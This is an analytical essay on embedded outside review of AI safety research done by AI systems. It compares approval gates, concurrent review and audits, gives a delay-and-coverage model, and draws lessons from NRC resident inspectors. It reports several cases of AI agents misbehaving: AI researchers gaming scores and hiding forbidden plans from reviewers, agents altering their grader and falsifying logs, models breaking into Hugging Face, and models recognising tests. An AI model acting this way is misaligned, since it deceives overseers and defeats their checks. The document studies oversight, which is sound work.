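# Concurrent embedded review of automated AI safety research

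## What concurrent embedded review is

In concurrent embedded review, outsiders with continuing access to a project examine the work while it is under way. The reviewers usually come from a government agency or an independent research group, and they read the records, question the staff and follow the work. Regulators have used arrangements of this kind for decades in nuclear power, banking and meat production, and in 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies promised to admit outside reviewers under similar arrangements. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) call this an embedded assessment in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Embedded evaluators carry it out from inside the company with employee-like access, meaning nearly the same access to systems, documents and staff as the company's own risk assessors have.

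AI companies are giving AI systems more of their safety research to do. That research can go from idea to result in days, and the company can use the result directly in its next model, so an outside reviewer has to decide when to examine the work.

### Safety research done by AI systems

Much AI safety research concerns alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. A researcher picks a fault, such as a tendency to deceive, proposes a change in training, tries it, and checks that the fault is gone and nothing else has broken. In automated research, AI systems do much of the planning, experiments, analysis or writing. This is attractive partly because it is cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) estimate that an automated researcher costs roughly $4 an hour in model use, compared with the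 $150 an hour they paid experienced humans.

In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had to repair an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 had to reduce ten faults at once, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). It could write training data but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions and scored them with Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated adversarial conversations and grades its conduct. The winning solution, a set of about 2,400 training examples, closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect one. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

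Now suppose that, outside an experiment, an AI system reports that 2,400 examples remove a fault, and a company trains its next model on them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, describes a research programme that works this way. Copies of one generation of AI work with human researchers to develop alignment techniques for the next generation. The programme ends with an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming, that is, not covertly working against its developers. If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the new model, which then helps assess its own successor. An error missed in one round can therefore weaken the checks in the next.

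The report on the 2,400 examples could be wrong in several ways. The score might miss what matters, because Chen and colleagues measured only ten faults and did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. The AI might also have cheated. Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that automated researchers proposed in the study. Most of these were resubmissions of an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In eight cases the AI tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer that had to approve it. None of the 39 was a method that the study reported as its best.

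A result obtained without cheating can also fail to carry over to other models. The Decoder reported on an earlier Anthropic experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on getting a strong model to learn well from a weaker one. They recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two models, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The experiment used small open models, and the gain vanished when Anthropic tried the best method on its production model, Claude Sonnet 4. A reviewer might have caught cheating by reading transcripts, but someone had to run the method on a larger model to find out whether it worked there.

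### Before, during or after

**Prior approval**, or gating, is a rule that work may not proceed or be used until a reviewer has agreed. In the example, the gate could come before the experiment, when the reviewer has only the AI's proposal to judge, or after it, when the company wants to use the examples in its next model. At the later gate, the reviewer can examine the result but can see the dozens of abandoned attempts behind it only in records.

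**Retrospective audit** examines work after it is finished or in use. The auditor reads the logs or repeats the tests once the next model exists, perhaps with customers already using it. This delays nobody, and the auditor can use evidence of how the model behaved in practice. But any fault the auditor finds is already in the model, and possibly in other work the model has helped produce.

In **concurrent review**, the reviewer follows the work during the 60 hours. The reviewer can see which solutions failed, ask why the AI dropped a promising one, and request a test for a fault that Petri does not cover, before the company commits to the result. Hospitals use the same terms when they check whether patients are receiving the right level of care. According to *Determining appropriateness for rehabilitation or other subacute care*, concurrent checking is the most common and most useful form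 because staff can still act on it, for instance by moving a patient to a more suitable ward. Retrospective checks tend to report more inappropriate care, usually because the information that would have justified the care is missing, so a late review can raise false alarms as well as miss faults.

One project can use more than one of these modes. In the main part of Chen and colleagues' study, an AI monitor read each method's code before it ran and rejected any that broke the rules. After the runs, another monitor searched the transcripts for cheating. The study thus combined prior approval with retrospective audit, although AI models did the checking and no outsider took part. A company could add an embedded evaluator who follows the search itself, and require formal approval only at a few points, such as before starting a large training run or using a new technique in a model for release.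 Between those points, the research would continue without waiting. Charnock and colleagues note that outside tests of a model in training can run alongside the training, so they need not delay a release.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and stands to gain from embedding, but it is right that testing a finished model cannot prevent harm the model did during development.

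### Timing, access, power and employer

Embedded reviewers can differ in whether they are always present, see everything, can stop the work and answer to the public. The word "embedded" suggests all four properties, but in practice an arrangement may have any one of them without the others.

An embedded reviewer need not be present continuously. The evaluation group METR placed one person at Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between reviews at the developer's discretion, on a fixed schedule, after a particular event, or without notice, and a continuous presence, which they recommend. The choice makes a large difference for automated research. Unless the dates happened to coincide, an evaluator who comes every three months would miss a 60-hour project and could only audit its result afterward.

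Until recently, most outside evaluators sent questions to a model over an external connection and studied the answers. Employee-like access adds internal systems, staff and unpublished documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from one where the auditor relies heavily on information the company supplies to one where the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. It describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. Working in the company's offices does not determine how much a reviewer may see or which level of assurance the review reaches. When OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had promised.

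Concurrent reviewers may or may not have the *power to halt*, which is the authority to stop or pause work rather than just see it. Charnock and colleagues list four ways to handle a serious finding: no formal procedure, referral to a senior employee responsible for safety, referral to an oversight body such as the board, and referral to a government body. In every case, somebody other than the evaluator decides whether the work stops. An evaluator who saw an AI researcher gaming its scores could report it and perhaps publish it, but could not stop the work. At the other extreme is American meat inspection, where slaughter for human food may not take place unless a federal inspector is continuously present.

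*Who employs the reviewer.* Government inspectors draw a public salary, but the evaluators now entering AI companies mostly come from private organisations, and some take fees from the companies they assess. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for payment at market rates but refuses work where the payment depends on the outcome. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also rules out such payment and says that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant business with it. An evaluator whose fee does not depend on the findings still hopes for the next contract, which is presumably why Brundage and colleagues want alternative payment models explored urgently.

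Employment affects the risk of capture, the best-known weakness of close review, in which a reviewer drifts towards serving the interests of the organisation under review. In an essay on oversight of AI companies, Michael Bennett distinguishes material capture from cultural capture. Material capture works through incentives, most famously the prospect of a better-paid job at the firm. Cultural capture can happen even if nobody is dishonest, as reviewers come to share the outlook of colleagues they like and admire through daily contact. Embedding makes cultural capture more likely, because the familiarity that lets a reviewer understand the work also makes it harder to judge the work impartially. Confidentiality makes capture harder for anyone else to notice. The usual remedies are to rotate reviewers between firms and to make them wait before taking a job in the industry. Charnock et al.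 also suggest that the embedded team's colleagues who do not work at the company should periodically check its findings.

### Supervision, continuity and dedication

Bennett mainly aims to analyse the popular picture of a regulator with an office inside the plant. In Bennett's account, the practice of nuclear and financial regulators has three components.

Supervision combines a right to obtain information with discretion over how to act on it. Bennett takes the idea from the legal scholar Peter Wills. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes government supervisors who could read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff. If they found serious risks, they could delay a model's deployment, require changes to it or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Supervision is more continuous the more often information reaches the supervisor, whether through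 regular reports, automatic data feeds, unscheduled inquiries or standing meetings. Dedication is how much attention goes to a single firm. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, and those people came to know their bank's systems and personalities in a way that a roving inspector could not.

Physical residence is not on the list. It is one way of being dedicated, and Bennett regards it as an operational choice. It makes sense at a nuclear plant, where the danger lies in physical equipment. One American bank regulator posts staff permanently in the largest banks, while British regulators tend not to. Bennett expects AI to resemble finance, with visits needed mainly when supervisors examine a model's inner workings, which for security reasons should not leave the building. Charnock and colleagues put more value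 on physical presence. They accept that remote embedding is possible in theory, but they think that on-site evaluators learn more from staff and can handle secret material more safely. Both positions require continuing access, but they differ on how much of it can be remote.

The arrangements at AI companies have some of the continuity and dedication in Bennett's scheme but only half of the supervision, because the evaluators have information but no authority. Bennett considers authority necessary because it gives supervisors leverage when a firm doesn't want to listen. An evaluator without it must rely on publicity or on the company's willingness to act.

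Reviewers also differ in what they examine. Supervisors in finance mostly assess how well a firm manages its risks, and only occasionally examine the risks themselves. The AI arrangements of 2026 likewise focus on models, training and company practice more than on research results, such as the claim that 2,400 examples remove a fault. A company with excellent monitoring could still adopt a false result. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could stress-test a new alignment technique, and the evidence for it, before the company relies on it. Similarly, Bennett describes occasional deep investigations in which supervisors try to replicate a surprising safety evaluation.

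### The older practices

Nuclear power, banking and medicine have used close review of work in progress for long enough to leave a record. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps examiners continuously on site at banks with assets above $500 billion. In medicine, regulators sometimes read the evidence for a new drug in instalments before the application is complete, and independent committees examine the results of clinical trials while patients are still enrolled.

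These records bear on whether watching work in progress finds faults in time to act on them. But reviewers in the three fields have not had to keep up with a researcher that tries 50 ideas in 60 hours. It is harder to say whether concurrent review can still find faults in time when AI does the research, and the direct evidence is less than a year old.

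## The theoretical case: delay, coverage and how soon a fault is found

With so little direct evidence, the case for concurrent review of automated research still rests largely on an argument from other industries. Bennett identifies five conditions to explain why dedicated teams continuously supervise firms in banking and nuclear power but hardly anywhere else. Firms can game fixed tests, outsiders find the firms hard to understand, and safety inside them can deteriorate quickly. Accidents do enough damage to justify an expensive regime, and there are few enough firms for a regulator to afford it. Bennett admits that politics and history may explain the practice as well as good reasons do.

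Wills sets a stricter test in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), under which governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. Wills thinks the leading AI developers meet this test. Under the proposal, a law would forbid activities such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports and help spread good safety practice between developers, keeping their stronger powers in reserve. They would also learn about models that a company uses internally but has not announced, including any that do its research.

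### The five conditions applied to automated research

Banking has the clearest examples of gaming. Daniel Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) explains that nobody can directly measure the risk that a bank fails, so regulators use stand-ins, such as the capital a bank must hold to absorb losses on each kind of asset. An early international rule required capital only against credit lines longer than a year, so banks offered many that lasted just under a year. Regulators later imposed charges on all committed credit lines, and Tarullo, a law professor, has heard that some banks now offer "uncommitted" ones with an informal assurance that they will honour them. Banks do not formally report these, so a regulator needs somebody inside the bank to notice them.

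Safety researchers cannot measure alignment directly either, so they use test scores. Chen and colleagues chose their task partly because they could judge a fix by benchmarks set in advance rather than by open-ended human judgement. This makes the work easier to check, but it also gives the AI a fixed target. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, that was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it. Models can also learn to recognise tests. The rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of its training.

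Bennett is unsure whether AI companies are especially likely to game their regulators. The risk of gaming is clearer in automated research, because training rewards AI systems for high scores, so an AI may game a test even when the company is honest. An embedded reviewer can respond with a test that neither the company nor the AI expected.

The second condition, that outsiders find the work hard to understand, also holds, but it is a weaker argument for concurrent review. Nuclear engineers and bankers have agreed on measures of risk, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor core. AI researchers have no such measure, and Bennett takes this as a reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules. But without an agreed measure, even a reviewer with excellent access may be unable to tell a sound result from a false one.

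Access to working records does help with more ordinary faults. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites a study by Luo and colleagues of two open-source systems that automate research. The systems chose favourable benchmarks, let test data overlap with training data, misused metrics and selected results after the fact. A reader could easily miss these faults in the finished paper, and Luo and colleagues needed the logs and code to detect them. A retrospective auditor with complete logs could have found them too. Concurrent review has a clearer advantage when the signs of a fault disappear. Charnock and colleagues note that signs of scheming can increase during training and then become invisible in the finished model, so a later auditor might find nothing unless the company had saved intermediate versions.

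Automated research fits the condition about speed best. A bank can move money into a new kind of lending quickly, and Tarullo points out that bad loans may look sound until the economy weakens. A research programme that completes a project in 60 hours can also go wrong quickly, and a false result can look sound for a long time. In most fields, people eventually discover errors by using the result and trying again. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* explains that this may fail for alignment because developers cannot safely test an AI by putting it where it could do serious harm.

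Bennett assumes that the stakes in AI are at least comparable to those in banking and nuclear power. Within a research programme, though, the stakes vary greatly between results. A method that the AI tries and discards can do little damage compared with one that goes into the company's next model. High stakes therefore justify close review of the results a company is about to use. The discarded attempts matter mainly as evidence of how the AI arrived at the method it kept.

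Bennett counts 54 nuclear plants in the United States, eight bank holding companies under the fullest supervision, and three to six American frontier AI companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also want regulation to cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. The number of frontier companies may not stay small. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers a future in which advances no longer come mainly from a few big companies, and warns that trying to keep development concentrated in those companies could encourage regulatory capture.

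Reviewers' work grows with the number of research results, and one company can run thousands of research agents, so the number of companies is the wrong measure of that work. Banking has had a milder form of this problem. According to Tarullo, the combined assets of the five largest American bank holding companies grew from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by only about half between 2001 and 2022.

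### Objections and replies

Supervisors need discretion, but Wills accepts that they could act arbitrarily, hold back useful innovations or leave companies unsure how to comply. They may also be too lenient when times are good. In January 2006, American bank regulators proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. Over the following years, more than 500 banks failed, many after heavy losses on such loans.

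Tarullo's answer is to tie supervisors' discretion to the existing rules. Supervisors should stop banks from undermining the level of safety that the rules aim at, but should not quietly raise that level. This is harder to apply to AI research, which has few detailed rules. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contract with a short, published list of actions that an outside supervisor may stop, such as letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox (an isolated environment for running them). A concern would go first to a named senior person and then to the board, with a time limit at each step.

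Secrecy is a second objection. Supervisors promise confidentiality so that firms will speak openly, but this leaves the public with little idea how well the supervisors are doing. Tarullo observes that outsiders usually see how a bank was supervised only after it has failed. Secrecy can also hide regulatory capture, which economists have tried to measure among bank examiners. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed public report at least every quarter, from which the company could remove only sensitive information. These reports would let outsiders judge the reviewers' work.

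Continuous review is also expensive. Both sides must commit staff, and few organisations have people qualified to do the work. In finance, regulators usually recover the cost through fees on the firms. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to outweigh the cost. They point to OpenAI's report that, after its models broke into Hugging Face, it slowed model development for a time and suffered costly delays to its research. This gives some idea of how much an incident can harm a developer, but nobody knows whether embedded reviewers would have prevented this one.

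Wills adds that supervisors who hold sensitive information become a target for hackers, and reviewers could also carry secrets to a competitor. The replies to these concerns are fairly convincing. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, supervised rooms, checks on any material that leaves the building, and a waiting period before a reviewer may join a rival. They argue that a reviewer under strict terms could be less of a risk than an employee who may move directly to a competitor. If reviewers work on site, the company also doesn't need to open its most sensitive systems to outsiders over the internet.

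Reviewers' dependence on what the company shows them is harder to fix. Even a large team must rely on the company's summaries, and staff can always discuss a problem in private. Bennett replies that this problem is worse in every other form of regulation, and that a company suspected of hiding something risks a deeper and more costly investigation. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers compare documents with interviews and direct tests of the systems.

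In automated research, the AI that does the work may also write the records of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents under evaluation altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs. The researchers propose that a separate monitoring system should record what an agent does. A reviewer would need such a record before trusting a transcript, whether they read it the same day or months later.

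### A model of delay and coverage

A small calculation can show how much the benefit of concurrent review depends on speed and how much on coverage. Coverage is the share of the work that reviewers examine to a stated standard. The numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose that AI systems produce *N* research results a week and that a share *f* of them are flawed. Each week, people or AI systems build *g* further results on each flawed one. This continues for *L* weeks, the detection lag, until a reviewer finds the flaw. The further results are tainted, because they rest on something false. The number of tainted results that follow from one week's output is:

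**Tainted results = N × f × g × L**

In this model, a flaw does no damage unless someone builds on it, however long it stays hidden. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) likewise argues that delay alone is harmless, but that once an unchecked idea supports other work, each further step makes an error more damaging and the original reasoning harder to reconstruct. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes one way this could happen between AI systems, where one system cites another's claim as evidence and the claim later reappears as if somebody had confirmed it.

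Suppose a programme produces 100 results a week, 2% of them are flawed, and five further results a week build on each flawed one. The 2% is a guess, but it is close to the rate in the study by Chen and colleagues, where monitors caught cheating in about 2.4% of proposed methods. An audit after 12 weeks leaves 100 × 0.02 × 5 × 12 = 120 tainted results. Concurrent reviewers who examine everything and find each flaw within a week leave 10.

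Now suppose that the concurrent reviewers can examine only 20% of the results and that the audit finds the remaining flaws after 12 weeks. The part they examine contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 tainted results and the rest contributes 0.8 × 120 = 96, for a total of 98. The company could do equally well without embedded reviewers by holding the audit after just under ten weeks instead of 12. To halve the original 120, the reviewers would have to cover about 55% of the work.

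If prior approval takes two weeks and catches every flaw, there are no tainted results, but each week's 100 results wait two weeks, for a total of 200 result-weeks of delay.

| Arrangement | Tainted results from one week's output | Delay before results can be used |
|---|---|---|
| Audit after 12 weeks | 120 | None |
| Concurrent review of 20%, with an audit of the rest | 98 | None |
| Concurrent review of everything, one-week lag | 10 | None |
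| Prior approval, two-week wait | 0 | 200 result-weeks |

The choice depends on how much delay a company should accept to avoid one tainted result. Compared with the audit, prior approval adds about 1.7 result-weeks of delay for each tainted result it avoids. Compared with full concurrent review, it adds 20, which is hard to justify for ordinary work. If concurrent reviewers cover only 20% of the work, the added delay falls to about two result-weeks, and prior approval becomes a serious alternative. Even then, waiting for approval would greatly slow automated research. If every 60-hour project had to wait two weeks before the next could build on it, a chain of projects would spend about 85% of its time waiting.

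Reviewers with limited time can do better by choosing what to examine. If the 20% they pick contains 60% of the flaws, the total falls from 98 to 54. This is a reason to assign the same people to one company for a long time, since they may learn where its mistakes usually occur. An embedded reviewer achieves little if they see only a small, arbitrary part of the work.

### Steps that cannot be undone

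The formula holds only if the company can find the tainted results and redo them. But the company cannot recall a model whose weights it has published, or undo an agent's break-in to another company's systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over irreversible decisions exists only if someone can prevent or limit the action beforehand. If the company acts on a result after two days, a reviewer who finds the flaw after seven days is too late, and so is an auditor who finds it after 12 weeks. In such cases, prior approval is better despite the delay.

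Training a new model on a flawed result is a less clear case. The company can retrain the model, at some expense, if it discovers which result was wrong. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns that finding the wrong result may be difficult, because a false result absorbed into training data can shape later hypotheses and experiments without any single step appearing to be the cause.

Requiring approval only at the dangerous steps greatly reduces the delay. If five of the 100 weekly results lead to something the company cannot undo, a two-week wait for those five adds 10 result-weeks of delay, compared with 200 if all 100 wait. However, reviewers would need to identify the five in advance, and a result that looks harmless may later support an irreversible decision.

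### Assumptions behind the result

Perfect detection is the most generous assumption. If prior approval misses one flaw in five and the later audit finds the missed flaws, 24 tainted results remain. If concurrent reviewers examine everything but also miss one in five, 32 remain. In both cases, the missed flaws cause most of the damage, so better detection would help more than a shorter lag. The audit may also miss some of these flaws, which would then stay in use indefinitely. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that research on tasks that are hard to check will contain systematic, undetected errors even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

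The one-week lag is also optimistic. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised activity that led up to the Hugging Face incident, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A lag of nine weeks would leave 90 tainted results even if reviewers examined everything. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not treat this one case as typical. They want companies to publish how long each new generation of AI takes to build and how long an independent team takes to check it.

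The model also counts only results built directly on a flawed one, although tainted results can taint others. Suppose instead that every flawed or tainted result leads to an average of half a new tainted result per week. One flaw then taints about 129 results in 12 weeks, compared with half a result in the first week. The advantage of finding the flaw after one week rather than 12 grows from a factor of 12 to more than 250.

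However, a real programme cannot taint more results than it produces. With a 12-week lag, the original example has 24 undiscovered flaws at any time. The formula gives 120 new results a week that rest on these flaws, but the programme produces only 100. Some results must therefore rest on several flaws, and the formula counts them more than once. If the connections between flaws and results are random, about 70% of new results rest on at least one undiscovered flaw under the 12-week audit, compared with about 62% under 20% concurrent coverage and 10% under full coverage.

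Finally, the model treats flaws as independent, so that examining 20% of the results finds 20% of the flaws. But copies of one AI share weights and training data, so they may make the same mistake in many places. A small sample could then be much more useful, since a reviewer who recognised the mistake once could look for it everywhere else. Full coverage could also be nearly useless if the reviewer relies on an AI checker that also misses that mistake. *The Industrialization of Research* calls a check between AI systems with the same underlying architecture an echo rather than an independent test.

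## Resident inspectors at nuclear plants: what official evaluations found

The calculations of delay and coverage mostly assume that a reviewer who looks at a flaw will recognise it. American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors for almost 50 years, and official evaluators have described what the inspectors noticed, what they missed and what happened to their warnings.

### From a trial to a permanent presence

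The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects commercial reactors in the United States. Until 1978, its inspectors generally travelled to the plants from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979) points out that this system relied heavily on plant owners' competence and the accuracy of their documents.

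From June 1974 to October 1976, the agency tried basing two inspectors near plants, where they could cover four sites between them. Greher, Thompson and Slider (1980) write in *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* that these inspectors spent more time on site and knew the plants better. The trial produced no clear evidence that they had lost their objectivity, but two inspectors were almost certainly too few to settle the question.

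In 1977, NRC staff compared the trial arrangement with three more intensive ones. The agency could put an inspector at each site full time, keep inspectors there around the clock, or also have them watch the control room around the clock. A full-time inspector at each site would more than double the hours on site for 30% more money. The staff thought round-the-clock inspection would cost much more without making the inspectors correspondingly more useful. They preferred a full-time inspector at each site, but recognised that this option carried the greatest risk to objectivity, since one person would usually deal with the same company every day.

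The commissioners approved full-time residents in June 1977, and the first 20 started in 1978. In March 1979, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had a serious accident, and by the end of July the commissioners had approved at least two residents for most sites. Budget limits delayed the increase, but by 1981 every plant had at least one resident.

### An inspector's day and the route of a finding

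According to the NRC, resident inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' log, walk through the plant and watch tests and repairs. They check whether the company has fixed the faults it has recorded, and employees can bring safety concerns to them. They also make the agency's first assessment when something goes wrong.

A resident inspector can go anywhere in the plant without an escort. GAO thought this made surprise inspections less important, because staff cannot prepare for someone who is already there. An inspector from a regional office could take 30 minutes to get into a plant, which gave managers some warning.

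Residents are generalists. Specialists from the regional offices inspect subjects such as welding, radiation protection and security, and they can compare plants because they visit many of them. GAO considered these visits vital and warned the NRC not to weaken them as it added residents.

A resident who sees that workers have skipped part of a test on an emergency pump tells the plant's operators and, if the problem matters for safety, the NRC's managers. If agency staff decide the problem is more than minor, they document it in an inspection report and estimate how much it reduced the plant's margin of safety. They grade it Green, White, Yellow or Red, from least to most serious. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that a framework called the Action Matrix links a plant's record to the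 agency's response, such as further inspections. The company that runs the plant must correct a violation whatever its grade.

The power to shut down a plant belongs to the NRC, which can suspend or revoke the plant's licence. GAO reported in 2004 that the NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, in 1987, after it discovered control-room staff asleep on duty at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Written limits can also require a shutdown without an order from the NRC. For example, an operator who finds reactor coolant leaking through the vessel or pipes meant to contain it must shut the reactor down within 36 hours.

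In 1979, NRC officials disagreed about what a resident should do if they saw a safety valve in the wrong position during an accident. Some thought the resident should only observe, while others thought the resident should at least speak up. Nobody GAO interviewed thought a resident should ever take the controls.

### Watching work and reading records

GAO based its 1979 review on interviews with NRC officials, visits to two plants, conversations with industry and consumer groups, and earlier studies. It admitted that this evidence was subjective because the agency had no definite way to measure whether inspection was effective.

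The NRC wanted residents to watch work directly, but it had given them so many routine checks that they mostly reviewed records. One inspector feared that completing every prescribed procedure would leave too little time to look into anything else and that significant problems might go unnoticed. Residents said in a questionnaire that they spent 20 to 25% of their time on clerical work, and a few said up to 60%. Some spent about 15% of their time collecting the post, because the NRC worried that a company might tamper with letters delivered to the plant.

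Even so, according to Greher and colleagues, residents spent half or more of their time inspecting, compared with about a quarter for regional inspectors. GAO saw no need for round-the-clock coverage, which would have taken five or six inspectors per plant. Residents worked the day shift, when most maintenance and testing took place, and lived close enough to arrive within minutes of an accident.

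GAO was more worried about training. Residents spent seven days on a reactor simulator, compared with two or three months for someone seeking an operator's licence, and residents learned little about the particular plant they would inspect.

Residents also depend on colleagues elsewhere to interpret what they see. The NRC Office of the Inspector General invited 144 residents to complete a survey in March 2013, and 79 replied (*Survey of NRC's Support Provided to Resident Inspectors*, 2014). Only 51% agreed that they received timely, high-quality technical support on regulatory questions, and 53% said they could easily find the right person to ask at headquarters. They were happier with their working conditions. *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum, 2014), written by a former NRC instructor, notes that 88% felt they had good continuity in their posts and 78% thought the inspection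 rules were flexible enough. The survey measured how residents felt about their support, and almost half of those invited did not reply, so it provides little evidence of how many faults residents found or missed.

### Expertise and objectivity

The NRC's early code of conduct extended to an inspector's family. Residents had to be careful about which clubs their wives joined and who their children's best friends were, even in small towns where plant employees might be the only people with similar backgrounds. GAO thought this strictness was necessary but expected it to make residents harder to recruit and keep. It also warned that after a long time at a plant, a resident might start defending it against outsiders, because criticism of the plant could feel like criticism of the inspector.

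Today's rules discourage residents from social activities that involve plant employees, and residents must disclose any existing relationships with them. The NRC also limits how long a resident may stay at one plant, and it has changed that limit several times. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997), written by the NRC's most senior staff official, describes the earlier changes. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records the commissioners' decision on the latest extension.

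| Period | Limit at one plant | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| First years of the programme | 3 years | Objectivity |
| From 1981 | 5 years | Difficulty recruiting and keeping inspectors |
| From 1984 | No fixed limit | Forced moves would drive out experienced people |
| From 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh view of the plant |
| From 1998 | 7 years, at first as a trial | Lower relocation costs |
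| From 2025 | 10 years | Continued difficulty filling posts |

The agency has extended the limit mainly to save money or fill posts, not because anyone had shown that longer stays were harmless. Callan believed that the five-year limit had helped preserve inspectors' objectivity but gave no measurement of that objectivity.

The drawbacks of rotation are easier to measure. GAO found in 1983 that residents typically needed one or two years to get to know a plant, so a move after three to five years left them limited time at full proficiency. Callan compared staff records from April 1994 and November 1997. Residents' average time at their current site fell from 1.8 to 1.4 years, and senior residents' from 2.3 to 2.1. Many residents were therefore still learning about their plants. The share leaving the programme each year rose from 11% to 22%, although many moved to other jobs within the NRC.

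Staffing is still a problem. In its self-assessment for 2025, the NRC counted seven resident offices below 90% of their intended staffing, an improvement on previous years. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) also investigated inconsistent guidance on residents' tours and objectivity.

### Whether residents make plants safer

In 1979, GAO tried to determine whether resident inspectors had improved public safety, but could not. One official suggested counting the violations that residents reported. One resident had reported 14 in a year and another only two, but a low number could have meant a safe plant, a lenient inspector, or an inspector who left the citations to regional colleagues. Plant owners were enthusiastic about residents, mainly because communication with the NRC had become easier, but Greher and colleagues found that the owners were unwilling to say that residents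 improved safety.

Every plant has had a resident inspector since 1981, so nobody can compare plants with and without one to estimate how many accidents the programme has prevented. The earlier period, when the NRC was still introducing residents, is hard to use for this comparison. At the end of November 1979, 31 sites with reactors running or in testing had residents and 33 did not, but the NRC had chosen some of the sites based on where inspectors were willing to go, and the response to Three Mile Island was changing safety practices at the same time.

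Individual cases show that residents can find faults the company has missed. *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2010* (Lochbaum 2011) gives three examples of excellent work by on-site inspectors. It was written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC's enforcement. In one example, at Oconee in South Carolina, a vital safety system on one reactor failed a test. The company repaired it but insisted that identical parts on the other two reactors could not have the same problem. The inspectors kept asking until the company tested those parts, and both failed.

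He also describes three cases in which the NRC overlooked or dismissed a serious problem. At Indian Point in New York, the agency discovered that a liner meant to contain water had been leaking since at least 1993 but let the reactor keep running. The six cases were not a random sample, so we cannot infer from them how often inspectors succeed.

The same review covers 14 events that led the NRC to send special inspection teams. In one, the Diablo Canyon plant in California ran for nearly 18 months with vital emergency systems disabled. In nearly all 14, the owner already knew about the faults and could have prevented the event by promptly correcting them, so more inspection would have helped only if it had also made owners act.

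Lochbaum estimates that the NRC audits only about 5% of the activities at nuclear plants each year. Because coverage is so low, the choice of what to examine matters a lot, and the agency directs inspectors to the equipment and activities most important to safety.

### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had two resident inspectors while acid was eating into the steel head that closes the top of its reactor vessel. In this type of reactor, the cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Some of the nozzles, which are tubes that pass through the head, cracked, and acidic water leaked onto the head.

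In March 2002, the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head and discovered a cavity the size of a pineapple. An NRC team concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. In a preliminary analysis, the agency estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed. The two-year shutdown and the preparations for restarting cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

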